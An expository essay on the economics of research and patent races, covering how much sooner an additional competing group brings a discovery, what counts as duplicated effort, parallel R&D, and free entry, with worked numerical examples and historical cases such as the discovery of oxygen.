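# Patent races, priority races and duplicated research effort: how much sooner does one more group bring a result?

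## Races to be first and what counts as duplicated effort

In a research race, several groups try to solve the same problem, and the first to succeed gets most of the reward, such as a patent or, in science, credit for the discovery. Since the late 1970s economists have built mathematical models of these races, largely to find out whether competition makes research too fast or too costly. The models also bear on how much earlier a problem is solved when one more group joins those already working on it. A funder needs some estimate of this before paying for another team, whether that team would look for a drug or build a software tool that two other teams are already building for AI alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend).

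A discoverer may bring even an important result only slightly sooner, as the discovery of oxygen illustrates. Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated the gas in Sweden in 1771–72, at least two years before anyone else, according to Salvi (2021) in *Discovering Oxygen*. Joseph Priestley produced it independently in England on 1 August 1774. The essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses the case to distinguish a discovery's impact, which is its influence on later work, from a discoverer's incremental value, which depends on how much longer the world would have waited without that person. Oxygen's impact was huge, but Scheele's incremental value was low because Priestley would have found the gas anyway.

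The publication dates make Scheele's share smaller still. He wrote his book in the autumn of 1775, but it appeared only in the summer of 1777. The chronology in Frostburg State University's *When did Antoine Lavoisier discover oxygen?* records that Priestley had published promptly, so chemists would have read about oxygen at much the same time without Scheele. Priestley brought the news forward by three years at most, since chemists would have had Scheele's book by 1777 anyway. The gain was probably smaller, because the French pharmacist Pierre Bayen had collected the gas in April 1774 without realising what it was, and in October of that year Antoine Lavoisier, the chemist who later explained combustion, received a letter from Scheele describing how to make it.

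At the other extreme, nobody else was close to making the discovery. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online discussion, opens with Claude Shannon's information theory, whose nearest forerunner was about twenty years older and lacked the core ideas. One participant objects that a rival may have been close behind Shannon but never had the chance to publish. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note more generally that after a scientific race it is often impossible to find out how far behind the losers were. They allow exceptions such as the structure of DNA, which the biologist Peter Medawar was confident Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found very soon if Watson and Crick had not.

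The dispute here is over the runner-up gap, the time between the first success and the next one that would have come without the winner. Even a short gap can still mean a large benefit. Another participant in the same discussion imagines a field with one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year, which researchers can make only in a fixed order. Whoever makes next year's discovery this year brings all the later ones forward a year too, and the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the sequence runs. This holds only if every later discovery has to wait for this one and then follows at the old pace. The gain is smaller where researchers can work around a missing result.

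### Hazard rates, rewards and the planner

Suppose a group has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in any month if it has not solved it already. This chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far, is called the hazard rate. If it stays constant, the group takes 20 months on average. If an equally able group starts working on the problem independently, the two hazard rates add up, as in the model of two rival firms in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013). The chance that at least one group succeeds is then about 10 per cent a month, and the first success comes after about 10 months on average.

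The newcomer's speed-up is therefore about 10 months. A group's speed-up is how much earlier a result arrives, on average, because that group takes part. In half of all cases the newcomer loses and the result arrives no earlier. When it wins, the result arrives earlier by the runner-up gap.

The groups themselves usually compete to be first. Under a winner-take-all rule, the first to succeed gets the whole reward and later finishers get nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin treat this as an idealisation, since a second-best invention normally earns something, though far less than its quality would suggest. Patents come close to the rule, and so does science, where the reward is priority, the credit for being the first to make a discovery public. Scheele isolated oxygen before Priestley, but Priestley published first and is generally credited with the discovery. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues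 (1996) describe priority as an incentive to disclose.

To judge whether a race is wasteful, economists compare it with the choices of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who cares when a result arrives and what it costs, but not who gets it. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of two groups that can each succeed or fail. Costs aside, the planner doesn't mind whether only the first group succeeds, only the second does, or both do, but each group does. In the example above, the newcomer can expect to take the prize half the time, and all of that expected gain is the other group's loss. The planner counts only the ten months saved as a benefit, and the value of those months need not match a prize large enough to attract the newcomer.

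### Four kinds of repetition

Duplicated effort, as defined here, is work by one group that repeats another's and neither improves the result nor brings it sooner. This definition is stricter than the common one, which often counts any repeated research, and it is more useful for this subject. It distinguishes between four situations that look alike from outside.

The sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more groups a multiple. Dasgupta and Maskin hold that making the same discovery a second or third time adds no value, though they concede that co-discoverers rarely find exactly the same thing (two proofs of a theorem may use different methods). Any work the slower group does on the problem after the faster one has published is clearly wasted. The work it did before that is harder to classify. In hindsight it changed nothing, but nobody knew beforehand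 which group would be slower, and in the example above having two groups halves the expected wait, even though one of them always turns out to have been unnecessary. Because a planner has to decide in advance, they must judge whether the expected speed-up is worth the cost of a second group.

Historians seldom record failures, and Dasgupta and Maskin infer that counts of multiples understate how much research effort groups duplicate. *IGF-1R targeting in cancer* documents one run of failures, in which companies took 16 drugs against a single target, the receptor for a growth factor called IGF-1, into 183 cancer trials with 12,396 patients between 2003 and 2021, and regulators approved none of them for cancer. If the target was the mistake, the later drugs had little chance of succeeding where the earlier ones had not, and researchers learned hardly more from 16 programmes than they would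 have from a few. But the 16 failures do not prove that the target was the mistake, because most cancer drugs fail. *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* puts the failure rate in development above 95 per cent, and at a rate of 95 per cent, 16 unrelated drugs would all fail about 44 per cent of the time. Some of the trials were also unavoidable, since they began before the others had reported. The wasted trials were those whose failure people could have predicted from existing results. When groups fail in different ways, their effort is not wasted in this sense, because each tested something that might have worked.

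Secrecy about failed approaches produces a third kind of repetition. Akcigit and Liu study firms that hide their dead ends. A firm gains when its rivals work in the wrong direction, so it keeps quiet about what failed, and the rivals spend time and money failing again. This is pure waste, since disclosure would have prevented it at almost no cost. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki add in *Rewarding Failure* that a failed project produces information that improves the odds of later attempts if other firms get to see it. Akcigit and Liu cite the Polymath Project as an example of research without such secrets. In that project, 27 mathematicians worked openly on a blog and solved a generalisation of their problem in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to nobody repeating anyone else's dead ends. They contrast the project with Andrew Wiles's eight years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem in complete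 secrecy. The problems were too different for the comparison to measure the effect of secrecy, but it illustrates the mechanism.

Repeating an unpublished success is not duplicated effort if it makes the result available sooner. Priestley repeated what Scheele had already done, but his work let other chemists use the result earlier. The planner objects to Scheele's delay in publishing, but given that delay, Priestley's experiments were worth doing.

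Finally, a group may repeat a result on purpose to check it. Dasgupta and Maskin call independent confirmation "a different matter altogether" from rediscovery. Confirmation is useful because it lets others rely on the finding, but it can also delay publication. Scheele's book came out so late partly because his patron, the chemist Torbern Bergman, repeated many of the experiments so that he could state in the introduction that they were correct. Salvi reports the view that the book could have appeared a year earlier without Bergman. A year is a long delay when a competitor is about to publish, although the checking gave readers better reason to trust the book.

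### Why parallel work can be efficient

The reason to run several attempts at once is that no one knows which will succeed. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the strategy best suited to large technical advances where the right approach is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reworks a numerical example from a 1961 article by Nelson.

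Suppose an air force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design turns out to be good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. With probability 0.6 it turns out to be poor, and making it acceptable takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor falls to 0.36. The second prototype adds $10 million, but the air force has to finish a poor design less often, so the expected cost falls to $88 million. The table extends the calculation and adds Nelson's assumption that each month of delay is worth $1 million.

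| Strategy | Expected cost ($m) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Three at once is the best choice, although the air force will always discard two of the three prototypes. Scherer added the last row to cover an option Nelson had left out, which is to test one design and build the next only if the first proves poor. This is the cheapest strategy in the table but also the slowest, so the choice depends on how much saving a month is worth. Scherer concludes that, in general, the more benefit a finished project will yield each year, the more attempts are worth running in parallel.

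The best-known real case is the atomic bomb. American officials at first backed five methods of producing the material for it and carried four of them into production. In May 1942, each method was expected to cost about $100 million. The officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so an early choice of a single method could easily have been wrong.

The arithmetic depends on two conditions. The first is that the prototypes succeed or fail independently. If any flaw would be common to all the designs, so that they were all good or all poor, a second prototype would add $10 million and save no time. This is the worry about the sixteen cancer drugs. The second condition is that a single buyer sees every test result and stops the surplus projects. Rival groups have no such buyer, so they may go on spending after the outcome is clear. Dasgupta and Maskin argue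 that competition also pushes them towards approaches that are too similar. Nelson's example shows that a planner would often pay for parallel work, but not that a race produces the amount a planner would choose.

### Whether the losers' work still pays

A reader of the essay on impact and value argues that a losing group wastes none of its effort, because all of it shortens the time the group needs to understand and use the discovery. A group that was nearly there needs almost no time to catch up. The reader adds that a field with several groups that understand a result well should reach the next discoveries sooner, especially because the groups will branch out to distinguish themselves from one another.

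This is partly true. Lavoisier heated mercury oxide in September 1774 and recorded no gas. In October he heard about Priestley's experiments over dinner, and the following April he announced to the Academy of Science in Paris that he had isolated a breathable component of air. He went on to overturn the theory of combustion that both Scheele and Priestley had used to explain the gas. Although he had missed the discovery, he made more use of it than they did, and his own experiments had prepared him to do so.

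But "all" is much too strong, because a group that never joined the race can read the published result. By racing, the loser saves only the time it would otherwise have needed for reading and practice. If a competent group could absorb a result in two months, then a loser that spent twenty months on the problem recovers at most two of them. The other eighteen are lost, though it may have been reasonable to risk them when the group started. The loser recovers more when the result is hard to learn from a paper, or when the loser has built equipment that the next problem also needs, and recovers little when anyone can pick up the result and use it.

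Preparation of this kind does not always require a race either. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one merely from knowing that it was possible. Semiconductor research was advanced enough in many places that a group could have been ready to use the transistor without having tried to be first to invent it. What the losers of a race learn can bring later discoveries forward, which a planner would count as a separate benefit, but it comes too late to affect the date of the discovery they were racing for.

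## How much sooner one more competitor brings a discovery

In the earlier example of two groups, a newcomer cut the expected wait from 20 months to 10. This is the smallest case of a model that economists set out in three articles in 1979 and 1980. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each of n identical firms decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. Spending x gives a firm a hazard rate h(x), and the winner takes all. Extra spending always raises the hazard rate. Returns may increase at first, because a partly equipped laboratory can do little research, but they diminish once spending is high enough.

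Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, use much the same set-up to study how market structure affects the speed and riskiness of research. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, change the timing of the costs so that firms pay a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost until one of them succeeds.

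In all three articles, a group's past work does not affect its present hazard rate. A group that has failed for six years is as likely to succeed next month as one that has just started. The race is therefore memoryless, and each group's time to success follows an exponential distribution.

Suppose n groups work independently, each with hazard rate h. Their hazard rates add up to nh, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nh). One more group reduces it to 1/((n + 1)h), and the newcomer's speed-up is the difference:

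1/(nh) − 1/((n + 1)h) = 1/(n(n + 1)h)

The table applies this to a problem that would take a single group ten years on average (h = 0.1 a year).

| Groups in the race | Expected wait | Speed-up from the last group to join | Chance that this group is first | Expected runner-up gap if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | – | – | – |
| 2 | 5 years | 5 years | 1 in 2 | 10 years |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months | 20 months | 1 in 3 | 5 years |
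| 5 | 2 years | 6 months | 1 in 5 | 2 years 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | about 6 weeks | 1 in 10 | 13 months |
| 20 | 6 months | about 10 days | 1 in 20 | 6 months |

Once there are several groups, doubling their number halves a newcomer's chance of winning but cuts the time it saves to about a quarter. A group's chance of winning is therefore a poor guide to how much time it saves. The tenth group has a one-in-ten chance of making the discovery, but adding it brings the expected date forward by only six weeks.

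The time a newcomer saves also depends on how hard the problem is. The fifth group always cuts the expected wait by a fifth. That is six months if each group would need ten years alone, but 18 days if each would need one year.

### The chance of being first and the runner-up gap

The last two columns of the table multiply to give the speed-up, and this is true of any race, memoryless or not. Let T be the date on which the newcomer would succeed, and M the earliest date on which any of the others would. As in the two-group example, the newcomer saves the runner-up gap, M − T, if it wins and nothing if it loses. Averaged over all the ways the race could go:

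speed-up = chance of being first × expected runner-up gap when first

This holds for any joint distribution of T and M. The groups may differ in ability, their hazard rates may change over time, and they may tend to succeed or fail together. The only requirement is that M is the date when the others would have made the discovery without the newcomer. If they work harder or give up because it has joined, their actual discovery dates can't be used for M.

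In the memoryless race, the newcomer is first with probability 1/(n + 1). When it is, the other n groups are no closer to success than when they began, so without it the result would have come 1/(nh) later on average. Multiplying the two gives an average speed-up of 1/(n(n + 1)h), as before.

The identity also covers a newcomer who is better than the rest. Suppose the fifth group has twice the hazard rate of each of the other four. Its chance of being first rises from one in five to one in three, while the expected gap stays at two and a half years because it depends only on the other four. The speed-up therefore rises from six months to ten. Doubling the group's hazard rate does not quite double the speed-up, because some of the races it wins with the extra ability are ones it would have won anyway.

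Speed-ups of this kind do not add up across groups. In a field of five equal groups, losing any one of them delays the result by six months on average, but losing four delays it by eight years, rather than the two years that adding four six-month delays would give. A funder who supports most of a field therefore can't judge the whole programme by adding up the time each grant would save if the others went ahead.

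### What the memoryless assumption does

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can pull ahead. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, agrees, but uses the models as components of larger ones because the mathematics is convenient.

The memoryless assumption matters most for a group that starts late. Under it, a fifth group that joins after the other four have failed for three years shortens the expected wait by the same six months as one that was there from the beginning. This may be about right for a search in which each attempt is independent of earlier ones, such as screening compounds, but it is wrong for work in which progress accumulates.

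Fudenberg and colleagues study races in which a firm has to complete one stage before it can begin the next. Suppose there are two stages, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, so that a lone group still takes ten years on average. A second group that starts at the same time brings the result forward by an average of three years and nine months, compared with five years in the memoryless race. If the second group starts just as its rival finishes the first stage, the average speed-up is only 15 months. The late group has a one-in-four chance of completing both stages before its rival completes the second, and when it does, it finishes five years ahead on average. For projects of this kind, the simple formula greatly overestimates the speed-up from a late entrant.

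The assumption that effort stays constant over time is easier to defend. In a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, firms can change their effort at any moment, and they work harder and harder as time passes. Vickers attributes this to the model discounting the firms' costs but not the prize, and ending on a fixed date. When he discounts both and moves the end date further and further into the future, the firms settle on a constant effort, exactly as in Lee and Wilde's model. If nobody has succeeded after a year, the firms face the same race they faced at the start, so they have no reason to change their effort.

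### What the firm gains and what society gains

So far the calculation has concerned only dates. To find out whether a race attracts too much research, economists need to know what a firm expects to earn from it. With an up-front cost, the expected payoff is

V·h(x)/(r + H) − x

where V is the value of the prize when somebody wins it, r is the discount rate, and H is the total hazard rate of all the firms, including this one. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht). The firm's chance of succeeding in the next instant is proportional to h(x), and a prize won at that moment is worth V·e^(−rt) today. Adding this up over all future dates gives the first term. (Loury treats the prize as a perpetual income of V a year, which is worth V/r, so the formula in that article has an extra r in the denominator.)

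Suppose four firms are competing for a prize of $100 million, each with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. A fifth identical firm would have an expected prize of 100 × 0.1/0.55, or $18.2 million. Suppose the discovery is also worth $100 million to society on the day it arrives. Its present value is 100 × 0.4/0.45 = $88.9 million with four firms and 100 × 0.5/0.55 = $90.9 million with five. The fifth firm therefore adds $2 million, which is 11 per cent of its expected prize. The other $16.2 million is a loss to its four rivals, whose expected prizes each fall from $22.2 million to $18.2 million.

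In general, with n firms already in the race, the entrant's benefit to society is

r/(r + nh)

of its expected prize. The runner-up gap explains why. A winning entrant collects the full prize, but society only gains from having the discovery now and not when the next firm would have made it, which in this example is two and a half years later on average. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, avoiding that delay is worth about 11 per cent of the prize.

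The fraction is larger when there are few rivals or when delay is more harmful. It is 33 per cent if the entrant faces one rival and 5 per cent if it faces nine. If the discount rate were 20 per cent, the fraction would be 33 per cent even with four rivals. A high discount rate here represents anything that makes delay harmful, as long as it harms the firms and society equally.

All of this assumes that the prize equals the discovery's value to society. If the discovery is worth more than the prize, the entrant's social benefit rises in proportion. In the example with four firms, that benefit would match the expected prize only if the discovery were worth nine times the prize. Some discoveries may be worth that much. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations that found a median return of 56 per cent to society and 25 per cent to the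 innovating firm. These rates of return don't directly give a ratio of values, so they can't establish whether a multiple of nine is realistic, but they do show that a firm's reward can fall well short of what others gain. The paper also describes cases in which the firm gains more than society does, such as when a firm surrounds an invention with patents to stop others from improving on it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies racing to develop advanced AI. If a lab finishes a month earlier, the industry as a whole gains only by getting the prize a month sooner, because one of the labs will win it in any case. The lab itself also gains a better chance of winning. In this model, speed also increases danger, and each lab bears only its own share of the danger it adds, which gives it a second reason to go faster than the labs would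 choose together.

### Too much effort and too many firms

A firm already in the race faces the same distorted incentive when it considers spending more. Extra research brings the expected discovery date forward and takes some of the prize from the firm's rivals, and the firm counts both as gains. With four rivals and the numbers above, if a firm spends until its last dollar earns it exactly one dollar, that last dollar is worth only 11 cents to society. Loury's planner subtracts the rivals' losses, so it chooses lower spending for any given number of firms.

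Vickers points out that the payoff formula is the same as the one for firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to produce. When one of those firms produces more, the price falls for all of them. Similarly, a firm in the race that does more research lowers the expected return on each unit of its rivals' research. Customers benefit from the lower price, and the corresponding benefit in the race is an earlier discovery, but the formula shows that this gain is often small.

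Too many firms enter the race for the same reason. Suppose that taking part costs each firm $5 million up front and that there is free entry, meaning that firms keep joining until the next one would expect no gain. With the same prize and hazard rates as before, the nineteenth firm joins because its expected prize is $5.1 million, while the twentieth stays out because it would expect only $4.9 million. A planner would stop at three firms, because the third adds $5.7 million to the present value of the discovery, which covers its cost, but a fourth would add only $3.2 million.

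| | Planner's choice | Free entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3 | 19 |
| Expected wait | 3 years 4 months | 6 months |
| Present value of the discovery ($m) | 85.7 | 97.4 |
| Total cost ($m) | 15.0 | 95.0 |
| Value left after costs ($m) | 70.7 | 2.4 |

Free entry brings the discovery almost three years sooner and uses up nearly all of its value. The planner has no objection to an earlier discovery, but the sixteen extra groups cost $80 million and add less than $12 million in value.

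The example keeps every firm's hazard rate fixed, but in Loury's model firms adjust their spending as others join. Loury still finds that free entry attracts too many firms when research has increasing returns at first. If research never has increasing returns, ever smaller firms keep joining without limit.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz conclude more cautiously that competition in research may push innovation beyond the best level for society. According to Vickers, their comparison leaves open whether the market has more or fewer firms than a planner would want. They assume that each firm ignores its own effect on the total hazard rate. Free entry then always brings in too many firms if the prize equals the discovery's value to society, but it can bring in too few if the discovery is worth much more than the prize.

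### Costs that stop when somebody succeeds

The waste in the last example comes from costs that firms cannot recover once they have entered. If groups have only running costs, adding more of them to a memoryless race does not change the expected total cost. Suppose a group costs $1 million a year and again has a hazard rate of 0.1. Alone, it takes ten years and spends $10 million on average. Ten such groups take one year on average and together also spend $10 million, because the expected work is ten group-years either way. A planner would choose the ten groups, which on average get the result nine years sooner for the same money.

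This holds only if the losers stop as soon as somebody wins and starting a group costs nothing. Lee and Wilde include a fixed cost of entry, which brings back the earlier problem. Not counting this cost, an entrant can expect to earn (V·h − c)/(r + H), where c is its running cost. Society again gains only r/(r + nh) of that amount, even counting the running costs that an earlier success saves the other firms. Some firms will therefore pay the fixed cost when a planner would not.

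Real projects usually have both kinds of cost. Vickers sketches a combined model in which firms buy equipment at the start and pay researchers until somebody succeeds, but it yields few definite results. When deciding whether to fund another group, it helps to separate what the group would spend just to get started from what it could stop spending if a rival finished first. Only the start-up spending makes parallel work more expensive than the same work done in sequence.

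Firms can also put in too much effort when all their costs are running costs, because doubling a firm's effort usually more than doubles its cost. In Doraszelski's example, doubling the effort quadruples the cost, and two firms compete for a prize of 0.23 (in arbitrary units) at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Each chooses an effort of 0.167, and the expected wait is three years. If they colluded to maximise their joint payoff, each would choose 0.085, and the expected wait would be nearly six years. Racing brings the discovery almost three years sooner on average, but the firms' joint payoff is 12 per cent lower than if they had colluded.

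This result depends on the winner-take-all rule, however, which is Doraszelski's main point. If the loser can copy the invention immediately and at no cost, so that both firms receive 0.23, each waits for the other to do the work. Their effort falls to 0.073, and the expected wait is almost seven years. With the jointly best effort, 0.129, it would be just under four. In general, the firms do too much research if losing leaves a firm worse off than still being in the race, and too little if losing leaves it better off. Where the winner takes everything, a smaller prize can correct the excess. In the first example, a prize of 0.112, about half the original, would lead the firms to choose the jointly best effort.

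### Firms that can choose any distribution of dates

Memoryless races are a special case, so the tendency to hurry may come from their exponential distribution of discovery dates. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) drops that assumption. Each firm chooses its own probability distribution over discovery dates, including some chance of never succeeding, and its cost depends on the distribution it chooses. A firm might pick a safe project that will almost certainly finish in year five, or a gamble that will finish in year one or not at all.

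A firm that finishes at date t wins if no rival has finished before then, so it values that date at the discounted prize times the chance that all its rivals are still working. The planner values only the acceleration. It adds up the cost of waiting through each moment after t, weighted by the chance that no rival would have succeeded by then. This total is the runner-up gap converted into money. It can never exceed the prize, so the planner always has less to gain from an early date than the firm does. When hazard rates are constant, the planner's value is the same fraction of the firm's at every date, which is r/(r + nh) with n rivals.

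Whitmeyer proves that, for any deadline, a given firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by then in the competitive equilibrium as under the planner. This holds even though, in the model, a firm that has already raised its chance of an early success has to pay more to raise it further. Because the discovery arrives when the first firm succeeds, it also tends to arrive earlier under competition.

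The result still assumes that the winner takes everything and that the prize equals the discovery's value to society. These two assumptions matter most, because a discovery can arrive too late if it is worth many times its prize or if losers can copy it freely. The result also assumes that the firms' discovery dates are independent, which excludes groups that share an approach and fail for the same reason. Every firm has the same costs and commits at the start, so none can respond to a rival's progress. Finally, the chance of succeeding by a given deadline must become harder to raise as it grows, and an immediate discovery must cost more than it could earn.

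The planner in this comparison must keep the number of firms fixed and give them all the same distribution. An unconstrained planner might close half of them, or put one on the safe project and another on the risky one. Whitmeyer's theorem is therefore about how fast a given set of firms works, and it does not settle whether there are too many of them. It also establishes only that the competitive date is earlier than the planner's. The gap could be years or days, depending on the costs.

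## How the other competitors react when one more joins

The formula for a newcomer's speed-up assumes that the other groups carry on as before. But a group that hears of a new competitor may spend less because its chance of winning has fallen, spend more to stay ahead, or give up. Suppose four groups, each with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, face an equally able newcomer. Without the newcomer, the expected wait is 2.5 years.

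| Change in each rival's hazard rate | Total hazard rate with the newcomer | Expected wait | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.00 years | 0.50 years |
| 10 per cent cut | 0.46 | 2.17 years | 0.33 years |
| 10 per cent rise | 0.54 | 1.85 years | 0.65 years |
| 25 per cent cut | 0.40 | 2.50 years | none |

A cut of 10 per cent removes a third of the speed-up because four groups make it at once. If n equal rivals each cut their hazard rate by a fraction 1/n, they cancel out the effect of an equally able newcomer. That means a cut of 50 per cent with two rivals and 11 per cent with nine. A small reaction is therefore enough to wipe out the saving in a crowded field, where a newcomer saves little time anyway.

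### Up-front costs and running costs

Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends partly on when they pay for their research. In Loury's model, firms pay for everything at the start, as if equipping a laboratory that becomes useless as soon as somebody wins. In the example above, the laboratory is in use for an average of two and a half years with four firms, but only two years with five. The equipment costs the same either way, so each firm buys less of it when there are five.

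In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay running costs until the race ends, so a shorter race also costs them less. A firm then decides how hard to work by comparing what it gains from winning now with the expected value of staying in the race. A new competitor lowers the value of staying in the race but not the prize, so winning now becomes relatively more attractive and the firm works harder.

To compare the two models, suppose that the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and doubling a firm's hazard rate quadruples its research cost. Suppose also that costs are set so that four firms would each choose a hazard rate of 0.1. With up-front costs, when a fifth firm joins, all five choose about 0.0925, and the speed-up is four months, compared with six if all five had chosen 0.1. With running costs, staying in the race is worth $12.5 million to each of four firms but only $10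 million to each of five. All five choose about 0.103, and the speed-up is nearly seven months.

Even in Loury's model, the extra firm brings the discovery forward, provided that a stability condition holds: when one firm does more research, the others cut back only slightly. Also, each firm invests less as more rivals join only once at least two firms are competing. A lone firm gains from extra research only by getting the prize sooner, whereas a firm with a rival also improves its chance of getting the prize at all. In the example with up-front costs, a lone firm would choose a hazard rate of 0.111 and each of two firms would choose 0.118. For the same reason, a firm that does most of the research in a field may respond to new competition by doing more.

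Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, considers running costs more realistic, because a firm can stop spending once a rival has won. In that model, effort rises towards a fixed end date, and an extra rival makes each firm work harder at every moment before it. This effect shrinks quickly as the field grows. When the end date is still far off, a third firm raises the effort of the other two by 20 per cent, but a fifth firm raises that of the other four by less than 4 per cent. The 10 per cent rise in the table would therefore be a strong reaction by four firms to a fifth.

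These results assume that the losers get nothing. If losing pays more than staying in the race, as in Doraszelski's example of free copying, a firm eases off when its rival works harder. Reinganum gives an example in which every firm can copy the invention freely and sell it in competition with the others. Each firm earns four-ninths of a monopolist's profit if there are two firms, but only a quarter if there are three. According to Reinganum's formula, adding the third firm reduces each firm's effort so much that total effort at the end date falls by 16 per cent. The third firm delays the result because it lowers the profit that every firm can expect.

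### Free entry can cancel the whole speed-up

A newcomer can also change which other groups take part. If a firm pays F to enter and then c a year until somebody succeeds, its expected profit is

(V·h − c)/(r + H) − F

where, as before, V is the prize, h the firm's own hazard rate, r the discount rate and H the total hazard rate. Free entry brings this profit down to zero, which happens when

H = (V·h − c)/F − r

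Every term on the right describes an ordinary entrant or the prize, so subsidising one particular group doesn't change the total hazard rate. If the subsidised group contributes 0.1 to the total, the ordinary entrants together contribute 0.1 less.

Suppose that the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 5 per cent, each firm has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and entry costs $18.2 million with no running costs. Five firms enter, so the total hazard rate is 0.5 and the expected wait is two years. A foundation then pays for a sixth group to enter. If all five firms still took part, each would expect a prize of only $15.4 million, which would not cover its entry cost. One of them therefore stays out, and the foundation's $18.2 million does not bring the discovery any sooner.

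Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, prove that this also holds when firms choose how hard to work. The most profit an ordinary entrant can make falls as the total hazard rate rises, so it is zero at only one total. Fewer ordinary entrants remain, each working as hard as before. Anderson and colleagues apply the theorem to research cooperation in Lee and Wilde's race. If the partners reduce their effort, other firms enter until the total returns to its previous level. By the same reasoning, losing one group would not delay the discovery, because another would take its place.

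A funder can still bring the discovery forward by improving the terms for every entrant. If the foundation added its $18.2 million to the prize, a sixth firm would find it worthwhile to enter, and the other five would stay. The total hazard rate would rise to 0.6, and the discovery would come four months sooner. Asker and Baccara's *Subsidies, entry and the distribution of R&D investment* finds a similar contrast in a market where firms can pay for research that lowers their costs. Subsidising entry may leave consumers no better off, while subsidising research always raises welfare, even though it sometimes drives firms out.

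The cancellation depends, among other things, on rivals learning about the subsidised group before they commit their money. In the example, a firm that has already spent $18.2 million has no reason to leave when a sixth group appears, because leaving would not get the money back. A surprise entrant would therefore save the full four months.

The ordinary entrants must also have the same costs. If entry cost each of the five firms $15 million and every outsider $18.2 million, all five would still take part alongside the subsidised group, and the date would again move by four months. Anderson and colleagues show that when entry costs differ, extra research by one firm generally raises the total amount of research, even though fewer firms take part.

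The effect also depends on the new group's size. A subsidised laboratory with a hazard rate of 0.8 would drive out all five ordinary firms and still cut the expected wait from two years to 15 months. A very small group might displace nobody, because only whole firms can enter or leave. In the earlier example of free entry with 19 firms, expected profit would reach zero at a total hazard rate of 1.95, but the firms' combined rate is only 1.9. A group that added the remaining 0.05 would bring the discovery forward by about five days.

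The condition most likely to fail is that expected profit limits entry. *Scarcity of Ideas and Optimal R&D Policy* (Basov, Erkal and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which a scarcity of good ideas limits the rate of innovation whatever the reward. If only five groups have thought of a promising approach, each may expect a comfortable profit, and a sixth need not drive any of them out. The same is true if a shortage of trained people limits entry, or if groups live on fixed grants and would continue whatever their chance of winning. A funder can look for groups that would join if the prospects were slightly better. Most of the speed-up from one more group will probably disappear if there are many of these, but the calculation with fixed rivals is the better guide if there are none.

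### Races in which progress accumulates

In the models so far, a firm's past research does not affect its chance of making the discovery. When experience counts, a firm's reaction depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Fudenberg and colleagues begin with two firms whose hazard rates rise with experience. Each can either work at a fixed pace or quit permanently. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both carried on until the discovery, each would expect a loss.

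In this race, even a tiny head start decides who takes part. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower would then still expect a loss, so it would leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. It occurs even if the follower would have had almost as good a chance of winning as the leader.

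A newcomer that funds its own research would therefore stay out of such a race and would not bring the result any sooner. A newcomer with a grant that it must spend on the project could delay the discovery. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if firms could commit themselves to research no matter what, a less experienced firm could drive out a more experienced one. If the established group had a year's head start and left, the discovery would arrive up to a year later, on average, than if the newcomer had never existed.

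#### Followers that can overtake

A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, which means overtaking it in accumulated progress. This is possible in the two-stage race described earlier, where each stage has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, because a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader does. Suppose the prize is $100 million, research costs each firm $7 million a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. A firm that reaches the second stage with no rival still in the race can expect a profit of $52 million, which is enough to make both firms compete in the first stage.

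Once one firm has finished the first stage, the other could expect only $28.9 million from catching up, because it would still have to compete with its rival in the second stage. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the chance of catching up is worth $5.8 million a year, which is less than the $7 million it costs, so the firm quits. The expected wait for the result is then seven and a half years, so the second firm brings it forward by two and a half years instead of three years and nine months.

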